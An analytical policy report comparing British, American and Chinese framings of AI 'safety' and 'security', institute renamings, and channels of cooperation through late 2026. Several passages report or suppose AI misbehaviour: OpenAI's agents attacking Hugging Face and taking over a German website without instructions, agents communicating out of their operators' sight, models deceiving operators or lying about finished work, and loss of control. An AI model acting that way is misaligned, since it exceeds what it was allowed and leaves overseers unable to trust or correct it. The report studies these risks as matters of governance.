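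The American result is fragile. If the window moves one word at a time, as the published counts suggest, a single use of a word falls inside fifteen windows. In the American corpus, "robustness" appears in exactly fifteen windows, and so does "reliability", which ranks second. So the finding that American officials think of safety as robustness seems to rest on one use of each word. The scores imply that the whole American corpus has only about 2,000 windows, against roughly 6,200 for the Chinese one. The link between *anquan* and "stability" is somewhat firmer, because "stability" appears in 135 windows, or about nine uses, and 128 of those windows also contain *anquan*.

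The paper can't directly test whether Western usage moved closer to *anquan*, because it has no British texts and does not compare usage before and after 2025. It gives some support to the ordinary reading of Chinese policy, in which *anquan* has a lot to do with social order. But "incommensurability" is too strong a word for the result, because a test for whether a model can help make a pathogen measures much the same thing in Shanghai and London, even if the officials who ordered it wanted to keep different things stable.

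### Where each side files seven harms

The table shows where the UK institute, the US center and Chinese policy documents place seven harms. The last column combines several bodies because China has no single body with the same role as the two institutes.

| Harm | UK institute | US center | Chinese policy documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a bioweapon | Security, under "dual-use science" | National security, under biosecurity | Catastrophic misuse, in advisory frameworks |
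| A cyberattack | Security, as a research domain of its own | National security, under cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, with binding laws |
| A model that deceives its operators | Alignment and control research | Covert behaviour if the model is an adversary's; otherwise a control incident, once it acts | Loss of control, in advisory frameworks |
| Biased hiring | Out of scope; left to the parent department | Not among its six tasks | Discrimination, in the generative AI standard and the frameworks |
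| Politically unwelcome output | Out of scope | Not among its tasks for American models | Content security, first on the standard's list |
| Child abuse images | Criminal misuse | Not named in its tasks | Content security, with other pornography |
| Foreign propaganda in a model | Not named; "human influence" is closest | "Malign foreign influence", in adversaries' models | Ideological security and "cognitive warfare" |

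The three columns overlap most on bioweapons and cyberattacks. The renamings did not produce that overlap, because the British evaluation plans of 2023 and the American taskforce's remit of 2024 already covered both dangers.

In 2023 the British institute planned to test models for discrimination, and the Chinese generative AI standard lists nine kinds of it. Britain later dropped bias, which made its list less like the Chinese one and counts against the convergence claim. The effect is modest, since the Chinese standard covers public chatbots and might not apply to a biased program that a company uses internally to rank job applicants. Sheehan and Singer also consider discrimination a supplementary concern in China's binding rules.

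Britain and China both work against sexual images of children, but they classify the harm differently. The UK institute treats it as a crime and works on it with the interior ministry. The Chinese standard lists pornography as a violation of "socialist core values", alongside subversion and separatism. A British and a Chinese tester could ask a model for the same forbidden picture, get the same refusal and record it under very different headings.

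Britain, China and the United States all address deceptive models, but they differ most in what they do about them. Britain funds and staffs research on the problem, while China issues advice to developers. The American response depends partly on where a model comes from, because the center's tasks mention covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

### American tests for foreign political narratives

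The last row of the table is the best evidence that a Western government has moved towards *anquan* in substance. NIST assigns the center to assess "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, and the administration's action plan called for it to examine how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points. An American agency was therefore supposed to ask a chatbot political questions, judge the answers and treat bad ones as a national security matter.

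On paper, this looks much like the Chinese content tests. Both need a list of sensitive subjects, a set of questions and someone to decide which answers are unacceptable. American officials now also worry that Chinese models might subject Americans to something like the "cognitive warfare" that TC260 fears. This part of the center's work began with the renaming, unlike the tests for weapons and hacking.

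The Chinese and American systems are less alike in what happens when a model fails testing. A Chinese company that is unable to satisfy the regulator cannot legally launch its service to the public. The American center can publish a critical report, but people can go on using the model. The tests also differ in aim, since Chinese testers check whether a model departs from their own state's account of events, while American testers check whether it repeats a foreign state's account. None of the center's six tasks includes grading American models on their politics, and Lutnick attacked censorship in his statement.

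The claim would be hard to reject if the center began testing American models for unwelcome political opinions and the government kept those that failed off the market. The record up to August 2026 suggests the opposite, since the center had reportedly stopped publishing even its findings on Chinese political content. Britain never took part in testing for political content. Its institute had ruled out work on freedom of speech, and the joint finding on Kimi K3 that Khanna cited concerned safeguards against hacking.

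### China's list was already growing

The best argument against convergence is that the two sides were changing in opposite directions. The British announcement of February 2025 listed only harms caused by people misusing AI, while Chinese officials were adding dangers that can arise without any misuse.

That change began long before the renamings. Sheehan traces it to scientists with access to the leadership. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. Gao and his co-authors thought the result would inevitably be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Gao had already led a study session on AI for the Politburo, one of the Party's top leadership bodies. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, warned of human extinction in a paper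 with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Official language followed over the next three years, through the Third Plenum and the successive TC260 frameworks, and by 2026 Xi Jinping was also talking about loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the World AI Forum that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also spoke of strengthening "the line of security" and preventing "abuses and malicious use", so the speech addressed misuse and loss of control together. MIRI, an American non-profit concerned about extinction from AI, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. The memo collects encouraging statements and contains little about how Chinese leaders would weigh them against economic growth.

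Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name while China was moving towards what the British government had meant by "AI safety" in 2023. If the lists now overlap more than they did, the change on the Chinese side explains much more of the increase than the British renaming does.

But "opposite directions" is also too simple a description. Britain narrowed its press release much more than its research, since the institute expanded its work on misalignment after the renaming. The description fits the American center better, since none of its tasks is to find out why a model pursues the wrong goal. In China, the growth is mostly in words. In AI Proem's podcast interview *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, Sheehan separates three stages: people talk about a risk, official documents mention it, and someone acts on it through binding rules or serious testing. He saw large increases in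 the talk and some in the documents, but no binding safeguards against catastrophic risks. He was also fairly confident that Chinese companies tested much less intensively than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Sheehan considers this delay fairly normal for a country that thinks it is behind, because developers who are catching up expect someone else to meet the new dangers first. That explanation is plausible, but it is less reassuring when some Chinese models are only months behind, as the British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed for cyber skills.

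The convergence claim is therefore true only in a much weaker form than its four steps suggest. British officials use "security" more broadly than they did in 2023, and the American center took on one task that superficially resembles Chinese content security. Neither change makes Western governments protect what the Chinese state protects. The shared interest in misalignment, which matters most for joint research, did not come from the renamings.

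### The dispute over "imagined convergence"

Specialists on Chinese AI policy have been arguing about whether Chinese thinking is moving towards Western thinking. Their arguments do not concern the renamings, but they bear on how much the two sides share.

Sheehan told Colville (2024), in the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that when Party officials spoke of AI *anquan* in the past, they mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. He said that in the previous year they had begun to use the term in a sense closer to the Western one, with catastrophic risks in mind. He thought there was now an area where the two scientific communities "might be talking about the same thing". This cautious claim concerns scientists and some official documents. In the same interview, Sheehan said the internet regulator was still constantly testing models and revising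 what counted as unacceptable content.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, went further and found "a surprising consensus" among leading developers. Singer compared a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to have signed the Seoul commitments. Signatories of both texts promised red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and an internal organisation to keep frontier systems safe. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer inferred that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. In Singer's view, China often restates an international idea in the Party's own language before joining the international effort.

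Singer also reports differences, one of which matters a great deal for misalignment. The Seoul commitments centre on companies naming red lines, which are levels of danger they will not cross, and deciding in advance what to do if a model reaches one. The Chinese pledge has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models, but it does not centre on such limits, so a company could keep its promise to test for dangerous behaviour without having said what result would make it stop. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to encourage AI.

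In a July 2025 response for the China Media Project, Colville called the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence." Colville named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those who saw Chinese and Western views coming together. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville replied that the companies, many of which had helped write the content standard, had made their pledge inside a system of political control.

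Colville accepts that both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Colville's more troubling point is that political control of AI can itself be a danger. Colville cites Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, who lists the use of AI by authoritarian governments to manipulate information and shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On this view, AI safety ought to prevent something that Chinese regulators do in the name of *anquan*, and a better translation would not remove that conflict.

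Much of the dispute arises because the writers are asking different questions. Sheehan and Singer mainly ask whether catastrophic risks have joined the Chinese list, while Colville asks what comes first on the list and whom it protects. Sheehan and Singer concede most of Colville's point in their later article, since they expect political content to keep its leading place in China's binding rules. Colville's evidence doesn't show that the concern about loss of control is false. Two scientists who contributed to the content standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. Colville mentions this as a sign of how far the Party's view reaches, but it also shows that the same people can work on censorship rules and on catastrophic risks.

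The main disagreement is over whether China sincerely wants to deal with catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) allowed that Chinese motivation to do so "might be limited", and thought the government backed China's counterpart to the Western institutes mostly to gain a part in global discussions. However, Sheehan and Singer, who both work at Carnegie, argue that the second TC260 framework was written chiefly for Chinese readers. The authorities released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations meetings where China presented a different AI initiative. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would probably have released the framework at those meetings instead. The official English translation suggests that the government also had foreign readers in mind.

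Events since July 2025 have made "imagined" look too strong. A third framework, Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay all treat loss of control as a serious problem, and the essay addresses the Party's own members. Clark's word "same" also looks too strong. A Chinese developer must still file with a regulator that cares about models' political answers, but gets only advice about models that might deceive their operators. Sheehan himself warns in the AI Proem interview that it is naive to read every *anquan* in a Chinese document as a sign that China cares about AI safety in the Western sense.

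### Chinese reactions to the renamings

Chinese commentary on the new names appears to be scarce. The clearest example comes from Zhao, who wrote fifteen months after the British announcement and used it to introduce a proposal about vocabulary. Zhao illustrates the renaming with a diagram and concludes that "safety" and "security" must have different meanings in English, because the British institute kept its initials and replaced only that one noun.

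Zhao therefore reads the renaming in almost the opposite way to the convergence claim, as showing a distinction that English makes and that Chinese technical writing has no settled way to express. Zhao does not say whether the British government had moved closer to Chinese policy, and does not discuss the American center. Zhao writes in a personal capacity, so the paper is not evidence of what Chinese officials think. They do not seem to have commented publicly on either country's change of name.

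The Chinese language may be part of the reason, since the two British names are normally translated the same way. The American change is easy to see in Chinese, because a literal translation of "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" does not contain *anquan*.

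## How Chinese and Western bodies have worked together since 2025

Changes in vocabulary show little about whether Chinese and Western institutions work together. Since 2025 they have talked often, signed several joint statements and written a few papers together. But Chinese and Western government bodies do not appear to have jointly tested any model, although Western governments test Chinese models without Chinese help.

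### The international network

The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 so that government bodies could compare their methods of testing AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and China does not belong to it.

The members soon began testing models together. One exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institution took part. Another, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. An agent that leaks a customer's data causes a safety failure, but it may do so by mistake, so tests of this kind are weak evidence about misalignment.

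After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as the network's coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) points out, and does not replace it with "security". Members still use both words in the names of their national institutes. Singapore has an AI Safety Institute, for example, and France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

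The new name suits the work quite well. UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide the purpose of a test before running it, describe the method fully enough for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the results are. Tests should also cover different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work in one and fail in another. Members had not agreed on how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, or on which details of a dangerous test to withhold.

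Neither list includes misalignment, but some of the advice would still help with it, such as reading transcripts for signs that a test went wrong. METR relied on transcripts to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for evaluators outside the companies. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. The members plan to work on AI agents next. That would bring them closer to the problem of misalignment, because an agent has more chances than a chatbot to act on an unintended goal.

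China seems unlikely to join the network while the United States holds its current view of it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China would be joining a body that the United States founded and uses partly to counter Chinese influence. The same announcement credits the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" with founding the network, although the center took that name seven months after the network began.

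### China's counterpart

China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, a few days before Britain renamed its institute. The association debuted on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, describes it as a research network and puts development before *anquan*, the reverse of the English order.

The Chinese name is more accurate, because the association links existing institutions and is not a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the government think tank behind the revised company commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of the association found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it also advised the government. Some members test models, but the association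 wasn't built as a testing body like the British institute. It is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

This makes the association an awkward partner. A British official who wanted to run a joint test would have to arrange it with a particular laboratory, and anyone who wanted a binding promise would have to go to a ministry. The association is more useful for conversation, because it brings together alignment researchers and people who advise the leadership, and it can invite foreigners to its events, as it did in Shanghai in July 2025.

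### Scientists' reports, statements and papers

Scientists have gone further than governments in working together on misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is their broadest channel for this work. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua was a senior adviser. The British institute has continued to provide the report's secretariat since replacing "safety" with "security" in its own name. Contributors assess published evidence, including evidence on loss of control, and have to agree on what it shows, but they don't run experiments for the report.

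The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, followed a conference in Singapore the month before. More than 100 people contributed, including researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, American universities and leading Western AI companies. It divides future research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Misalignment comes up in all three, because a developer has to detect an unintended goal, try to prevent it and be able to intervene if prevention fails.

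The contributors also argued that competitors can share some safety research without giving up an advantage, as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents. Singapore was well placed to host the discussions because it belongs to the international network and is on good terms with Beijing. However, the document only lists priorities. It provided no funding or computing power, and researchers in Beijing and Boston could both follow it without working together.

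Senior scientists also meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and Yao issued a statement on ensuring the "alignment and human control" of advanced AI. They asked governments to require safety assurances from developers before release and to agree on red lines that other countries could verify. No other shared text from these years addresses misalignment so directly. But the signatories speak only for themselves, and although some have influence with their governments, they can't commit a ministry or a company to anything.

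Joint Chinese-Western papers on misalignment exist, but a published count of them is hard to find. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) has authors from Fudan University, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as from Western safety organisations such as Redwood Research. It proposes four minimum safeguards for when AI agents do much of the work of developing AI, but reports no shared experiment. Both the British directors and TC260 were warning about the danger of such automated development by the autumn of 2026. An earlier survey of alignment research, which a Peking University group led in 2023 with co-authors at Western universities, also mainly synthesises existing work.

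Reading and writing together takes few resources and exposes no secrets. But an experiment on why a frontier model deceives its operators may require the model's weights or training records, which companies and, increasingly, governments guard.

### Unofficial talks

Academics and former officials also hold Track II dialogues, whose participants know how their governments think but do not officially represent them. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* notes that these dialogues have grown in number. It also lists what the governments had agreed on earlier: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI could do serious harm; joint support for United Nations resolutions; and limits on AI in the control of nuclear weapons.

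The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, runs one such dialogue with Tsinghua on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". That interest is in preventing AI from escalating a conflict that neither side wants. This subject is very different from research into why a model cheats on a test, although both are classed as AI risk.

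Some Chinese participants want a more technical agenda. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy recorded a discussion with scholars from Tongji and Fudan universities and a researcher from Alibaba. They discussed cooperation between technical communities on frontier model safety, the need for shared terminology, and whether Track II dialogue is "merely talking".

### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

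Before 2026, the American and Chinese governments had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and those went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also describes a mismatch, but says the meeting was about military uses of AI. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or failed because of unrelated disputes.

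Chinese experts were asking for another attempt at official talks before the leaders met in 2026. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the talks to resume in January, and that the *People's Daily* described AI safety risks as a shared challenge just before the summit.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the idea as discussed but not yet formal, which fits the four months that passed before anything happened. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side wanted to agree on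 best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". That is a security aim in the ordinary English sense, and it would not address a model that misbehaves while its rightful owner is running it.

By September, the attack on Hugging Face and reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in the spring had made that kind of misbehaviour hard to leave out. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report of September 5 in the Jerusalem Post, describes the planned American agenda. The United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. It was also worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking skills of Mythos. It planned to complain about distillation, or training a model on another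 model's output, which it accused several Chinese companies of doing. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the meeting in New York on September 20. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work. The talks did not cover chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, so they avoided the argument that had dominated Geneva. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A finance minister and a trade negotiator can agree on whom to contact about an incident, but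 they are less obviously the people to discuss how training shapes a model's goals.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, welcomed the proposal because it did not require trust. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides only had to recognise that they shared vulnerabilities. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun listed losing control of AI agents, cyberattacks and biological dangers among the shared risks. He wanted the governments to name the responsible departments, define which incidents require notification and have officials meet technical experts regularly.

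Others doubted that anyone would answer the phone. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought the two sides could easily set up a notification system but questioned whether they would use it well.

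Companies have no part in the plan so far, and the events of July suggest this is a serious gap. OpenAI's leaders did not understand the early signs that their agents were communicating, so they could not have told Washington, and Washington could not have told Beijing. If a company is slow to report to its own government, warnings sent over a hotline between governments will also be late.

### What the Washington summit produced

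Trump received Xi in Washington from September 23 to 25. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had ended "without a formal AI agreement". The leaders signed no AI treaty, but within hours both governments began publishing lists of outcomes that included an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

China and the United States published separate texts, with small differences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the White House's describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set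 up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's English text, published the next day, still uses "AI".

In their passages on AI, the two governments wrote about "risks" and "incidents" and didn't use "safety" or "security". This was perhaps the easiest way to avoid the problem of translating *anquan*. CBS News and other outlets put "safety" in their headlines.

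"Incident" also has translation problems. It could mean a criminal using a model to attack a hospital, a model breaking out of a test by itself, or somebody stealing a model's weights. Three weeks after the summit, American agencies published their definition of a control incident, which would separate the second case from the others. No public record shows that Beijing has accepted that definition or offered another.

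### Shenzhen and the weeks since

Bessent was more specific in a speech on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before developers release them and for keeping people in charge of the technology. If the exchange happens, it will be the closest the two governments have come to technical cooperation, though it would still be less than running a test together. Bessent also had to allow for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

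EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The US center, the American body best placed to judge whether a model had escaped its controls, had no permanent head.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to address AI risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety coordination" in its headline and "AI security risks" in the line below, presumably both translations of the same word, *anquan*, in Xi's remarks.

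The next day, Bessent said in an interview that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This widens the earlier understanding on nuclear weapons and limits what states may delegate, but it doesn't directly address misalignment. An officer who must approve a strike may still be relying on a system that has learned to report whatever gets approved.

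In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and described the American technological lead as the best defence against them. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions that week, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. It is unclear from the public record whether the two sides held the exchange on testing that he had forecast. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

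The channels differ a good deal in how far they have got and in whether they touch misalignment at all.

| Channel | Who takes part | Furthest step by early December 2026 | Misalignment | Word in its documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network | Ten members, without China | Joint tests and shared methods | Not in its agreed list; agents come next | "Safety" until December 2025, now neither |
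| China's association | Chinese institutions, with foreign guests | Talk | Some members study it | "Safety" in English, *anquan* in Chinese |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Chinese and Western experts | Shared assessment of evidence | Yes, under loss of control | "Safety" |
| Singapore Consensus | Chinese and Western researchers | Shared research priorities | Yes | "Safety" |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Shared statements | Yes, and central in 2025 | "Safety" |
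| Joint papers | University and non-profit researchers | Shared research, mostly surveys and recommendations | Yes | Mostly "safety" |
| American-Chinese dialogue | Both governments | Talk, and an agreement to set up an incident channel | No published agenda item | "Risks" and "incidents" |

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to turn some of this talk into a wider agreement. In September 2026 Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker that could use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he named the proposal the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Because the compact puts human control first, it deals with misalignment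 more directly than the American-Chinese dialogue does, and Burnham uses the word "safety" for it.

The choice of the G20 matters because China and the United States both belong to it. Britain already coordinates the international network, but an agreement reached there would not include China. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), an assessment for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both China and the United States.

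Washington currently looks harder to persuade than Beijing. The United States urged G20 members in early September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, and Trump repeated in Shenzhen, eleven days before Burnham's announcement, that he opposes global rules. Xi's public position is much closer to Burnham's. But China also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and it gives up very little by signing a statement of principles.

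Beijing may also question Britain's neutrality as a broker. Britain's institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans, and under its agreement with Canada, sensitive reports go through an intelligence alliance that excludes China. Incident reporting looks like the easiest part of the compact to agree on, since the two largest powers have already accepted the principle between themselves. Independent checks would require much more of everyone, including Britain, whose institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

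## Whether a security mandate helps or hinders joint research on misalignment

National security officials in Washington, London and Beijing now have a large say in AI policy, including policy on models that pursue aims nobody intended. Analysts disagree about whether this makes it easier for Chinese and Western researchers to study such models together.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue it jointly. Almost everything the American and Chinese governments discussed in 2026 was coordination. A shared experiment on a deceptive model would be collaboration, which is much harder to arrange.

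### Why a security mandate might help

The argument in favour has three premises:

1. Each state fears losing control of AI for its own sake.
2. Security officials have the authority to talk to a rival.
3. Rivals can act on a fear they both have without trusting each other.

The two governments don't need goodwill toward each other to fear a rogue AI. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, suggests that the Communist Party might fear one because it wants above all to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The think tank guesses that Beijing worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by Marina Zhang and Yuejin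 Du, argues that both governments want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains.

But a government can fear loss of control without having misalignment in mind. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, considers Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech his first known warning about losing control of AI specifically. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that safety researchers do. And if Beijing mainly fears American models, it has a stronger reason to ask about American safeguards than to open its own laboratories.

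There is better evidence that security concerns bring governments into talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior members of the Trump administration used to mock AI safety. Years of warnings about misalignment had not changed their attitude, but they began to take AI safety more seriously in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic briefed them on the hacking capabilities of its Mythos model.

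Officials who can start a conversation may not be able to discuss the science. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market American think tank R Street, objects to the Treasury's leading role because setting technical norms for AI safety isn't the department's job. Brookings recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

Officials can also end joint work they started. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, recalls that China and the United States jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years earlier. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, and only experts still meet there. Both governments presumably still want to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, so a shared fear and the involvement of the right ministries were not enough to keep official cooperation going.

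The standard example of cooperation without trust also comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

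RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson from the same case, that rivals may not need to trust each other but do seem to need some earlier contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, whereas the lack of such contact made it harder to share the technology with China and Pakistan.

A security motive can also undermine the talks it justifies. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, who defended dialogue as a way to learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit those vulnerabilities. A Chinese laboratory director who reads that will probably send people who listen carefully but share little about their own work.

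### Why it might hinder

The argument that a security mandate hinders joint research rests on how security organisations work. They treat partners as adversaries and classify their findings. They concentrate on people who mean harm, so work on misuse may displace work on misalignment. They also restrict access to their tests, because a test for a dangerous skill may help someone build that skill into a model.

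Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes the objection about adversaries in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao argues that if governments see every advance in AI as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most. Xiao also fears that governments will mistake a malfunction for an attack. Misalignment could cause this mistake, because an agent that hacks a foreign company without instructions looks to the victim exactly like one that somebody sent.

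Such suspicion already affects how some people in China hear American proposals. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes Chinese observers who think the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. According to Kimmel, Chinese state media have accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

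Rivalry between the United States and China is much older than any institute's security mandate, however, and it did not stop researchers from working together. According to figures collected by Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and still held that position in the latest complete data, from before 2023. A mandate has more effect on what researchers must do before they collaborate. Universities may ask them to look into a partner's military links, consult sanctions lists and check whether export controls cover the work.

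Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, though it depends on the subject. The British institute withholds details of its work on dangerous science but published its Mythos 5 study. That study lacks information about training, but no security agency was responsible for the omission. The American government has been more secretive. The Center for American Progress describes the government's arrangement for reviewing new models as a secret licensing system in practice, and notes that lawsuits seek to make the terms public. While the rules remain secret, Chinese researchers can hardly compare their own methods with them.

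Misuse has already crowded out misalignment to some extent. For example, the first American aim for the 2026 talks was to keep models away from non-state actors. But the two countries may not find it easier to agree on misuse. Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists with AI-designed weapons, because it sees the United States as the main threat. Gewirtz disagreed, pointing to the Party's habit of planning for the worst case. Still, work on misuse can reveal misalignment by accident, as the British hacking tests did in July 2026, if someone has the time and permission to investigate it.

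The worry about tests is justified for some subjects. RAND warns that a developer could use a test of a model's skill in cyberattacks to train that skill, by repeatedly running the test and rewarding the model for higher scores. The danger is much smaller for a test of whether a model lies about having finished its work, because most developers don't want a model that lies better, and a spy agency that wanted one could write such a test itself.

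A security mandate therefore does the most damage to joint work that involves dangerous skills, and misalignment research only sometimes does.

### What rivals could share

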